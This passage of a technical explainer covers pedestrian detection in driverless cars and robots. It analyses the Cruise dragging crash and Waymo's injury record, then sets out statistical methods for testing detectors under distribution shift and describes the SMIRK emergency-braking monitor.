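| 0 | Struck by the Cruise car | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Under the car | Stopped |
| 1.83 | Under the car | Set off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | Under the car | Stopped for good |

The car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The recall report says it "braked aggressively", but almost all the hard braking came after the impact.

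Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane. Yet the firm also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, about two seconds earlier. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. At that earlier moment, the Cruise car was roughly 23 metres from the point of impact, and gentle, steady braking at 1.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time, even after a half-second delay. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, since people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

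Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while the woman was in its lane, before anyone was hurt. The software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived, and she was. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react when she came back.

### How the software lost her

The driverless car detected the woman consistently and labelled her correctly until the Nissan hit her. Within a second of that collision, it was labelling and tracking her only intermittently.

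Her movement may have been as much of a problem as her posture. A typical tracker predicts where an object will be in the next image and looks for a matching detection nearby:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time elapsed.

The software estimated the woman's speed at 2.6 mph when a Nissan travelling at 21.7 mph struck her. If she then moved at the Nissan's speed, a prediction based on her old speed would have been wrong by about 0.9 metres after a tenth of a second and 4 metres after half a second. A tracker that detects nobody near the predicted position may drop her or start a new track, as if she were a different object. The redactions hide how Cruise's tracker worked, so this is only a plausible explanation.

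Once she was on the road, the software detected an unknown object and "occupied space" ahead, and braked. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, because the car could brake without first recognising a person.

At the moment of impact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors. They detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software had too few consistent detections to locate the rest of her, and its stored position for her was wrong, so it placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

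A wide-angle camera on the left of the car still showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A detector trained mainly on whole people could easily fail to recognize legs sticking out from under a car.

### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly based on what the car had hit and where. It treated all objects, including those it could not identify, as vulnerable road users unless they were motor vehicles or other large objects. Losing the label "pedestrian" therefore did not affect this choice, and Exponent rules it out as a cause of the dragging.

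The wrong position changed the car's response. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software rated a side collision as less severe and responded by pulling over to the outermost lane, out of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after coming to rest.

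The car dragged the pedestrian until a fault check detected that its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and the software stopped the car. Without that check, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote staff after hitting something. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn so much criticism for blocking traffic. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

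### What the recall changed

Cruise filed the recall on 2 November 2023 for all 950 copies of its driverless software. It wrote that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. To fix it, Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said a car with the update would have stayed still after hitting the woman.

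The recall report does not specify whether the new software locates a collision more accurately or keeps the car stationary more often. It mentions no change to how the car detects people, tracks them or predicts their movements, so an updated car might still have run over the pedestrian.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That looks optimistic, given that its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At one collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 39%. At one per 100 million, it is 5%. A single event is too little to determine the true rate, but it fits the higher rate much better.

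The update was never tested for long in cars driving on public roads without passengers or supervisors. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The law firm's report seems to be wrong in describing the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in Cruise's history. *Safety analysis of two Cruise robotaxi* (2023) describes an earlier one on 26 August, when a Cruise car hit someone in a crosswalk at 1.4 mph and an ambulance took the person away.

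### What the redactions hide

The day after the crash, Cruise staff showed or tried to show regulators a video that included the car dragging the pedestrian, but they did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. The law firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators.

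The technical evidence is also incomplete. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complains that the company blacked out even the number of cameras on the car. Most of the pages on what the software perceived just before and after the impact are blank. The visible parts don't include confidence scores for the woman or describe the training data, so outsiders cannot check how many images of people lying on a road Cruise used, or how often its detector missed them. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

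### How much of this was distribution shift

A person tumbling off a car and lying face down in the road is surely rare in street images, and tracking broke down just as she stopped looking and moving like a pedestrian. That pattern is what distribution shift would produce. But more training images of people on the ground would have addressed only some of what went wrong:

| Problem | Would such images have helped? |
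|---|---|
| The software did not anticipate the Nissan hitting her | No, she was upright and correctly labelled |
| Tracking broke down as she tumbled and fell | Probably, though her sudden speed was also a problem |
| The lidar saw only a raised leg at impact | A little, if the detector learned to infer a body from a leg |
| The camera showed her legs but the software did not track them | Probably |
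| The software kept no record that a person was missing | No |
| A side collision led to pulling over | No |
| The map mislabelled the edge of the lane | No |

Koopman calls the missing record the "vanishing pedestrian". The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and it set off 2.1 seconds after last labelling her a pedestrian. She could not have walked far in that time. If the software had been designed to keep the car stopped until it had accounted for everyone recently seen beside it, the car would have stayed still even without recognising her legs.

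A stricter rule for what to do after a crash would have been simpler still. If the car had stayed put after touching anything other than a vehicle, it would not have dragged her, regardless of what the detector reported or which side the software placed her on. The rule would have blocked some lanes after harmless bumps, but that is minor compared with the injury it would have prevented. Distribution shift probably helped cause the loss of tracking, but it was not the main reason the car dragged her.

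### Injury rates in driverless fleets

Waymo has driven much further than Cruise did. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites company figures of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison that separates out pedestrians seems to be by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). They divided Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and compared them with human crash rates for similar roads. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Crashes that injured pedestrians were also significantly rarer, by 92% according to Waymo.

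The researchers work for Waymo, so the company in effect funded the study. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the figures for human drivers depend on judgements about which roads are comparable and how many minor crashes go unreported. The study also covers little more than a quarter of the distance Waymo had driven by February 2026, which is far too few miles to compare pedestrian deaths.

Insurance data show a similar pattern. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. These figures do not separate pedestrians from other injured people, and Waymo researchers took part in this work too.

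### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its technology "immediately detected" her as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and the company claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026).

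If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 mph means that the car reacted about a quarter of a second sooner. This is plausible for a computer, but The Robot Report points out that it is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

The speed at which the car approached the school matters more than this comparison suggests. With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could therefore have stopped completely over the same distance from

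√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph.

The car might have avoided the girl if it had approached only about 1 mph slower. This calculation is rough, because Waymo's speeds are rounded and the girl was moving. But a human driver who slowed down because children were nearby could have done better than either the car or the driver in Waymo's model.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to examine whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA (2026) also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. The agency does not appear to have closed or upgraded the case since. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. Its preliminary findings differ from the first accounts, which described a double-parked SUV. Land Line reports that the girl got out of the last of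 five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between it and the car in front.

If Waymo's account is right, the person detector worked correctly, and distribution shift played no part in the collision. Because a detector can't find a child hidden behind a car, the software has to slow the vehicle in case a child is there.

### A good average and rare severe failures

A fleet can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers and still do something terrible that almost no human would do. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians over a certain distance and a driverless fleet injures eight. If the fleet then drags a ninth person under a car, it has still injured 91% fewer pedestrians than the human drivers. A count of injuries also gives the dragging the same weight as Cruise's 1.4 mph bump in August 2023.

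Even a large study can miss such a failure entirely. If a failure happens on average once every m miles, and the events are independent, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−n/m).

A failure that occurs once every 100 million miles has a 57% chance of not appearing in the 56.7 million miles of the Waymo study, and a 14% chance of not appearing in 200 million miles. The average can therefore be reliable for common crashes but give little information about rare ones.

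Driverless cars that run the same software also have the same faults. A human driver who drags someone under a car does not make other drivers more likely to do it, but all 950 of Cruise's systems had the same fault. Waymo's cars have had shared faults too. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). In November NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). But one software update can correct a shared fault in every car, provided that the company has found the right cause.

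## Testing a detector before release

Every copy of a detector has the same faults, so finding them before release is far cheaper. The usual test, on images held back from the training pool, finds few of them because those images share the pool's coincidences and gaps. Developers can also test on images in which those coincidences do not hold and on rendered scenes, report results separately for important subgroups, and estimate accuracy on unlabelled footage.

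### Test sets that break habitual links

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a test set of 50,000 photographs in which an object's position and surroundings give little clue to what it is. Nearly 6,000 online workers photographed household objects in their own homes. An app randomly picked one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a chair could be photographed on its side in a bathroom. The app then displayed a box on the phone's screen for the worker to line the object up with.

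The researchers tested six image classifiers, which name the object in a picture without drawing a box around it. The classifiers' accuracy on the test collection was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, the standard photo collection they were trained on, even for the kinds of object that appear in both collections.

To find out why, they ranked the rooms by accuracy for each kind of object and found an average gap of 15 points between the best and worst. The gap was also 15 points for camera angle, and 20 for rotation. But ranking produces a gap even where there is no real difference. Each kind of object had about 164 images, or 41 per room. If a classifier had the same 29% chance, its average, of recognising an object in every room, the best room would still score about 15 points higher than the worst by chance. For the three camera angles, chance would produce a gap of about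 10 points. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence about which factor matters, although the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) offers another explanation for part of the drop. ImageNet pictures often show a single object, whereas ObjectNet rooms contain several, and a classifier that names one other than the labelled object is marked wrong. This problem should affect detectors less, because they can box every object they recognise. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) added hand-drawn boxes to 18,574 ObjectNet images so that researchers could test detectors on them.

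Scores have since risen a great deal. *DINOv3* reports these results for large pre-trained backbones, each with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet:

| Backbone | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 69.7% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 54.5% |

The best models now lose about 10 points, and people score about 95% on ObjectNet by a preliminary estimate. But unusual company still causes trouble. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, scored how strongly pairs of objects go together in COCO photographs:

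NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b),

where p(a) is the share of images that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The score, short for normalised pointwise mutual information, is 0 if the two appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. Suppose 50% of the images in a collection show a person, 3% show a motorway and 0.15% show both. Chance would predict 1.5%, so the score is −0.35.

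For each kind of object, researchers compared photographs that also showed things it usually appears with and photographs that showed things it rarely appears with. Across five families of model, scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower with the unusual pairings. A specialised detector had the smallest gap. Larger models had a smaller gap, but more training data did not reduce it. Some of the difference could come from other features of the photographs, such as the size of the objects.

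WILDS tests for a different problem, a model's reliance on the places where its training images came from. Its iWildCam dataset contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. According to *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), one test set has new images from the training cameras, and another has only images from cameras not used in training. Koh and colleagues found that models did substantially worse on the unfamiliar parts of the WILDS datasets, and that existing remedies did not close the gap.

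The gap between scores on known and new cameras still hasn't closed. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mid-sized CLIP model with ordinary training had an F1, averaged over species, of 47.2% on known cameras and 35.6% on new ones. The paper's own training method raised these scores to 49.6% and 38.1%, which left the gap at about 11.5 points.

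A gap in accuracy between conditions isn't inevitable. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports a wildlife model that identified the species correctly in 90.1% of images from unfamiliar datasets, with little difference between desert, savanna and woodland.

ObjectNet excludes people for privacy, and the only detection task in WILDS is counting heads of wheat, so neither measures how well a detector finds people. A developer can still copy their methods by assigning volunteers a random posture, outfit and spot, and by testing only at sites that supplied no training images. The developer can also keep test clothes out of the training data, as Ono did with the garments in two of his three test scenes. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its images, and each image has a red border one pixel wide so that anyone can search for copies in other collections.

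Random assignment makes rare combinations common in the test, so the overall score does not estimate the miss rate on a real site. To estimate that rate, the developer has to weight each subgroup's result by its share of the people at that site.

### Rendered and generated scenes

Agarwal and colleagues used a renderer to compare standing and kneeling workers because, unlike volunteers, it can repeat a scene exactly while changing only a worker's posture.

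An early example is *Strike (With) a Pose*, in which Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) searched for poses that cause a classifier to fail. They took digital models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, and varied their rotation and position in front of a virtual camera. The classifier was wrong in 97% of poses. About three-quarters of the misclassified poses also fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of images, so the failures were not limited to one network. The 97% overstates the practical danger because many of the poses, such as an upside-down bus, are rare in real life. Like a test by people trying to defeat a system, the search finds weaknesses but doesn't measure how often they would matter.

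Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) turned this approach into a general tool, *3DB*. The user supplies digital objects and rooms and lists the factors to vary, such as viewpoint, lighting or background. The software renders the combinations, runs the model being tested on each image and records which factors are associated with errors. In one case, whether a classifier recognised a mug depended on the liquid inside it, which few people would have thought to test.

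Newer work often replaces the renderer with an image generator. Gairola and colleagues used one to make STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 pictures that includes pairs of objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs, such as a toaster and a giraffe. A program chooses the objects and writes a caption describing where each one goes, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates the scene. SAM3 then looks for every object in the caption, and other models check for objects that aren't in it. 44.6% of the pictures passed.

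Generated pictures look more like photographs than most renders do, but the generator redraws the whole scene each time, so two pictures with different partners may also differ in lighting, size and background. Only averages over many pictures are informative. A renderer is better for changing one factor while keeping the rest fixed.

The checks may also make the test easier. If SAM3 can't find an object after three attempts, the scene is dropped. This removes botched drawings, but also good ones that SAM3 fails to recognise and that other detectors might well have had trouble detecting too. A similar filter in the construction pipeline discarded kneeling workers.

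It is uncertain how well a failure in simulation predicts one on real images. To test 3DB, researchers photographed real objects in a room they had also modelled. The classifier was usually either right on both versions of a scene or wrong on both. This is encouraging, but the objects and the room were simple. In the construction study, recall depended heavily on which digital workers the researchers used.

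Gairola and colleagues ran blinded user studies and concluded that rendering faults do not explain the gaps in STRANGE-Bench. However, an image that looks right to a person can still contain patterns that disturb a network. A better check is whether a remedy works equally well on generated images and photographs. When the researchers pasted objects into training images next to things they rarely appear with, the gap shrank by up to 23.0 points on generated images but by at most 1.6 points on photographs. A developer who had tested only on generated images would have expected a far larger benefit than the photographs showed.

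Simulation is therefore an inexpensive way to decide what to photograph. If a detector misses rendered workers under a panel, the developer should photograph real workers under a panel and test the detector on those images. Success in simulation is weaker evidence than failure, because the renders may lack conditions that cause misses on the site, such as mud on clothes or dirt on the lens.

### How many people each subgroup needs

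Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting recall for every important posture, along with the number of people and a confidence interval. The interval matters because a poor detector can get a perfect result on a few people.

Suppose that a detector has a true miss rate p for kneeling workers, and that testers show it n of them, each an independent trial. The chance that it finds all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

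(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a detector misses none of the n people in a test, testers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. With a higher miss rate, it would have missed at least one person in more than 95% of such tests.

The construction pipeline kept 84 people in low poses. Even if a detector found all 84, its miss rate for such poses could still be as high as 3.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 people in low poses, and the detector would have to find them all. Low poses made up 2.23% of the pipeline's people overall, so at that rate testers would have to label about 134,000 people to get enough.

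Each person the detector misses raises the bound:

| Number missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | People needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 1,050 |

Testing many subgroups also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. To have 95% confidence in the bounds for all 14 of the construction pipeline's pose groups at once, testers can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. The bound for a group with no misses is then −ln(0.05/14) / n, or about 5.6/n.

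Public datasets provide enough examples of common postures. The European street images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, for example, included about 49,000 people with a bent elbow. Testers usually have to stage rare postures.

### Why neighbouring frames do not count

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. A worker who kneels for ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames a second. If the detector finds him in one frame, it will probably find him in the next, because his clothes, his posture and the light are nearly the same. Finding him in all 300 is therefore only weak evidence that the detector will find other kneeling workers.

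A standard correction estimates how many independent people a set of repeated images is worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of images per recording and ρ is the correlation between results within a recording, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for exact repetition. Take 3,000 images of kneeling workers from 30 recordings of 100 images each. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth about 59 independent people. The bound after a perfect result is then about 5% instead of 0.1%.

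Agarwal and colleagues removed nearly identical poses from neighbouring frames, but the remaining poses could still come from the same workers on the same day. They therefore calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole recordings at random, with replacement, and recomputing the result. This gave an interval of 1.51% to 3.23% for the share of low poses. Treating every person as independent would have made the interval only a little over half as wide. The 3,762 people in the data gave an estimate about as precise as roughly 1,100 independent people would have given.

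Redrawing whole recordings works poorly when there are very few. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which tests a model for British wildlife, muntjac deer and red squirrels had only three images each, all from a single sequence. Each species was missing from many of the redrawn samples, and when it appeared, its score was usually 0 or 1. The method also fails after a perfect result, because no redrawn sample contains a miss and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In that case, it is safer to use 3/n, where n is the number of recordings.

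Even a large, well-designed report covers only the subgroups that someone has named. Testing 3,000 people in each of the 729 combinations of conditions mentioned at the beginning would take about 2.2 million people. Testers have to choose which combinations to try first, and renders can help them decide.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Collecting footage at a new site is easy, but labelling it is slow. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the footage alone.

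One starts from a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared many models on familiar and unfamiliar images and found that, for many kinds of shift, the results lie close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each percentage point is harder to gain. Once researchers know a and b, they can predict a new model's accuracy on the unfamiliar images from its accuracy on familiar ones.

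However, finding a and b requires measuring at least a few models' accuracy on the unfamiliar images, which someone has to label. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoid this labeling by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. They found that where accuracy follows a line, agreement between neural networks usually follows a line with nearly the same a and b.

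The line is less reliable for models with different training. In the table of current backbones, Web-DINO and Franca are 1.1 points apart on ImageNet but 15.2 points apart on ObjectNet. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), further training of a small CLIP model, which matches images with text, raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 64.4% to 66.6% but lowered it on ObjectNet from 54.7% to 51.0%. Its accuracy on sketches rose by almost five points, so a result on one unfamiliar dataset may not hold for another.

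Detectors can also score above or below what the line predicts. *DINOv3* includes a measure of this called effective robustness, which is a detector's score on unusual images minus the score predicted from its ordinary COCO score. The published figures imply a prediction of about 30% for the DINOv3 detector, which scored 66.4%. A developer who relied on that prediction would have rejected an excellent detector. Accepting a poor detector because its predicted score was too high would be more dangerous.

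A simpler estimate uses the model's confidence scores. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold on labelled images so that the share of answers scoring above it equals the share that are correct. They then estimate accuracy on new images as the share of answers scoring above the same threshold. If 90% of answers on familiar images are correct and 90% score above 0.6, but only 78% score above 0.6 at the new site, the estimated accuracy there is 78%. The method fails if confidence scores stay high while accuracy falls, as apparently happened in the Air Force's missile program. Applied to a detector's boxes, it would estimate precision but not recall, because a person the detector misses has no box to score.

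### Box stability, step by step

Methods made for detectors have to take the position of the boxes into account. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) uses the observation that a good detector's boxes move little when part of its internal computation is missing. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Run the detector on the unlabelled images and store its boxes.
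2. Run it again with some of its internal features set to zero at random, a procedure called dropout.
3. Match the boxes from the two runs and average their overlap (IoU). This is the stability score.
4. Calculate the stability score and the true average precision on many labelled sets of images, and fit a line through the results.
5. Read off the precision that corresponds to the stability score of the new footage.

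Suppose that labelled sets with a stability of 0.90 have an average precision of 70%, and sets with a stability of 0.80 have 55%. The estimate for a new site with a stability of 0.84 would then be 61%.

The paper reports that stability correlates strongly with average precision, including for pedestrian detection. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) proposes a more efficient method that also uses confidence scores. Both build on *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020), which estimated a classifier's accuracy from the statistical distance between the new images and the training images.

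Box stability is unreliable when the detector misses the same people in both runs. If it never detects workers lying under panels, they have no boxes to compare, so the score depends only on the workers it does find. The fitted line may also be wrong for the new site, because a line fitted to images with artificial fog and blur may not hold for unfamiliar postures. The result is also an average precision, which doesn't give the miss rate at the robot's own threshold.

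Comparing two different detectors has a similar weakness. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times, and the same sum works for people in images. If detector A finds 90 people, detector B finds 80 and both find 72 of the same people, the estimated total is

90 × 80 / 72 = 100,

which gives A a recall of 90%. But the sum assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. If there were also 20 kneeling workers whom neither detector can find, the true total would be 120 and A's recall only 75%. The two detectors probably trained on similar photographs, so shared blind spots are likely.

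Garg and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every shift, because each relies on some assumption about how the new images differ from the old ones. A developer can't check that assumption without labelling some of the new images.

### A test plan for an invented site robot

Suppose a firm has built a robot that carries solar panels across building sites at walking pace in daylight, and has chosen a detector that did well in cross-dataset tests. Before testing the detector, the firm fixes the software version, the confidence threshold and the pass marks, so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the results.

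The engineers begin with 200 rendered scenes. They vary posture, clothing, light, carried objects, hidden body parts and camera height one at a time, then combine the settings that caused the most misses. They use these results and the site's accident records to choose five groups for the real test: workers who are standing, kneeling, bent double, lying under a panel or carrying something that hides their upper body.

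They then recruit 300 workers from 15 sites that supplied no training images. An app assigns each worker a random outfit, spot and direction to face, and the robot drives towards the worker once in each of the five conditions. A supervisor holds a separate brake. The robot fails a run if it has not begun to stop when it reaches a line marked well short of the worker. The 1,500 runs take four minutes each, or 100 hours in total.

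If the robot stops in time in every run, the miss rate in any single group is below 1% with 95% confidence. For all five bounds to hold at once with the same confidence, each has to be raised to 1.5%. Each worker appears only once per group, so the runs are closer to independent than video frames are. However, workers at the same site still share its light and background, so the firm should also report the results by site.

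A bound of 1.5% is not good enough by itself. If the robot approaches ten kneeling workers a day, it could still fail to stop for one of them about once a week. Tightening the bound to 0.1% would require testing with about 4,600 workers, so it makes more sense to add protection that does not rely on recognising people, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot for any object in its path.

The engineers also count needless stops by driving the robot for 100 hours along routes with nobody in the way but plenty of tarpaulins, posts and jackets on hooks. If it makes no needless stops, the true rate is below three per 100 hours, by the same rule as for missed people.

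Next, the robot collects two weeks of video at the first customer's site while a person drives it. The engineers calculate box stability and compare the detector with a second one. They use these results to decide whether to delay the release, but never to approve it. They also label 1,000 images drawn at random from different hours and places, and another 1,000 in which the boxes were unstable or the detectors disagreed. The random images give an estimate of recall for the kinds of people who are common at that site. The others help the engineers find new kinds of failure, but including them in the estimate would make it too low.

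The engineers also check whether the detector's results on the renders predicted its results with real workers. If the detector missed many rendered kneeling figures but found every real one, the firm should improve its digital workers before it relies on them again. On the last day, the firm invites a few workers to try to get past the robot unnoticed, and reports their results separately from the miss rates.

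If the robot fails the full test and the engineers retrain the detector on the failures, they need 300 new workers for the next one, because success on people the detector has trained on is very weak evidence that it will detect others. Repeating the full test is therefore expensive, so the engineers should use renders and a small practice group while they are still making changes, and save the full test for a version they expect to pass.

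## Monitoring a detector in use: the SMIRK braking system

Tests before release cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A runtime monitor can catch some of the others by checking the detector while it works. Carmakers seldom publish how their monitors work, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents one in full. SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians. It runs only in a driving simulator, and the researchers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They came from a Swedish research institute and several engineering firms, and they published SMIRK's code, its 185 GB of images and their argument that its detector is safe.

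### What SMIRK is designed to do

An operational design domain states the conditions in which a system should work. SMIRK's domain is a single-lane country road through open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

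The pedestrian must also be upright, so people sitting or lying on the road are outside the domain. The researchers chose ideal conditions so that they could make a complete safety argument, but the conditions they left out can still occur on a real road.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision at the current speeds.
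2. If that is less than four seconds, the latest camera image goes to YOLOv5s, a small member of the YOLO family, which looks for a pedestrian.
3. If YOLOv5s finds one, an out-of-distribution check compares the contents of the box with the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The check in step 3 can therefore cancel braking for a detected pedestrian but cannot start braking for a missed one. The researchers chose this design after comparing the hazards of missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver has almost no chance to counteract a sudden needless stop. This reasoning suits a car whose driver is steering and watching the road, but it weakens if drivers start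 to rely on the system.

### How out-of-distribution detection works

Out-of-distribution detection methods compute a score for each input and trigger a response when the score crosses a threshold set using familiar data. They differ mainly in how they compute the score.

SMIRK uses reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, here about a thirtieth as long, and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Because it has practised only on training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x₁ to xₙ are the original pixel values and x′₁ to x′ₙ the rebuilt ones, the error is

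MSE(x) = [(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²] / n.

SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared pixel error exceeds 0.004. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this threshold corresponds to a typical error of √0.004 ≈ 0.063, or about 6% of the brightness range.

An energy score uses the network's raw outputs f₁ to f_K, one for each class, before the network converts them to probabilities:

E(x) = −log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)].

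Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one large output and therefore a low energy, so a high energy is a warning.

A feature-distance score measures how far an image's features z are from those of the training images. One version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the average μ of the training features and a matrix Σ that describes their spread:

d(x) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested another version, the distance to the fifth-nearest training image.

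Engineers can set the threshold so that, say, 5% of familiar images exceed it. Researchers then describe a monitor with four measures:

- the true positive rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags
- the false positive rate, the share of familiar inputs that it flags
- AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect)
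- FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%

Some papers treat familiar inputs as the positives, which reverses the meaning of the two rates.

### What the check did to the results

Borg and colleagues generated their images with eight digital pedestrians. They trained the detector and the autoencoder on three of them, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. For the final test they kept back a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids that SMIRK should ignore. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model led this test. These are the results for objects within 80 metres:

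| | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| Pedestrians without a box | 210 | 2,972 |
| False or badly placed boxes | 330 | 23 |
| Such boxes per 100 images | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The check rejected every cube and pyramid. It removed 307 bad boxes and added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each bad box removed. The ratio would be different on a real road, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian.

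All the misses that the check added were within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to brake. In the results by sex, 2,546 of them, or 92%, were images of men. The construction worker was the only man in the final test, so the check had evidently rejected these images of him. It raised his miss rate from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the woman's rose only from 0.11% to 0.13%. The paper names children as the hardest group and doesn't discuss the worker.

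His clothes probably looked unlike those of the three people in the training images. If so, the check worked as intended, because it flagged a person who differed from the training data. But SMIRK responds to such a flag by not braking. It also keeps rejecting an object after rejecting it once, so a single high score can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

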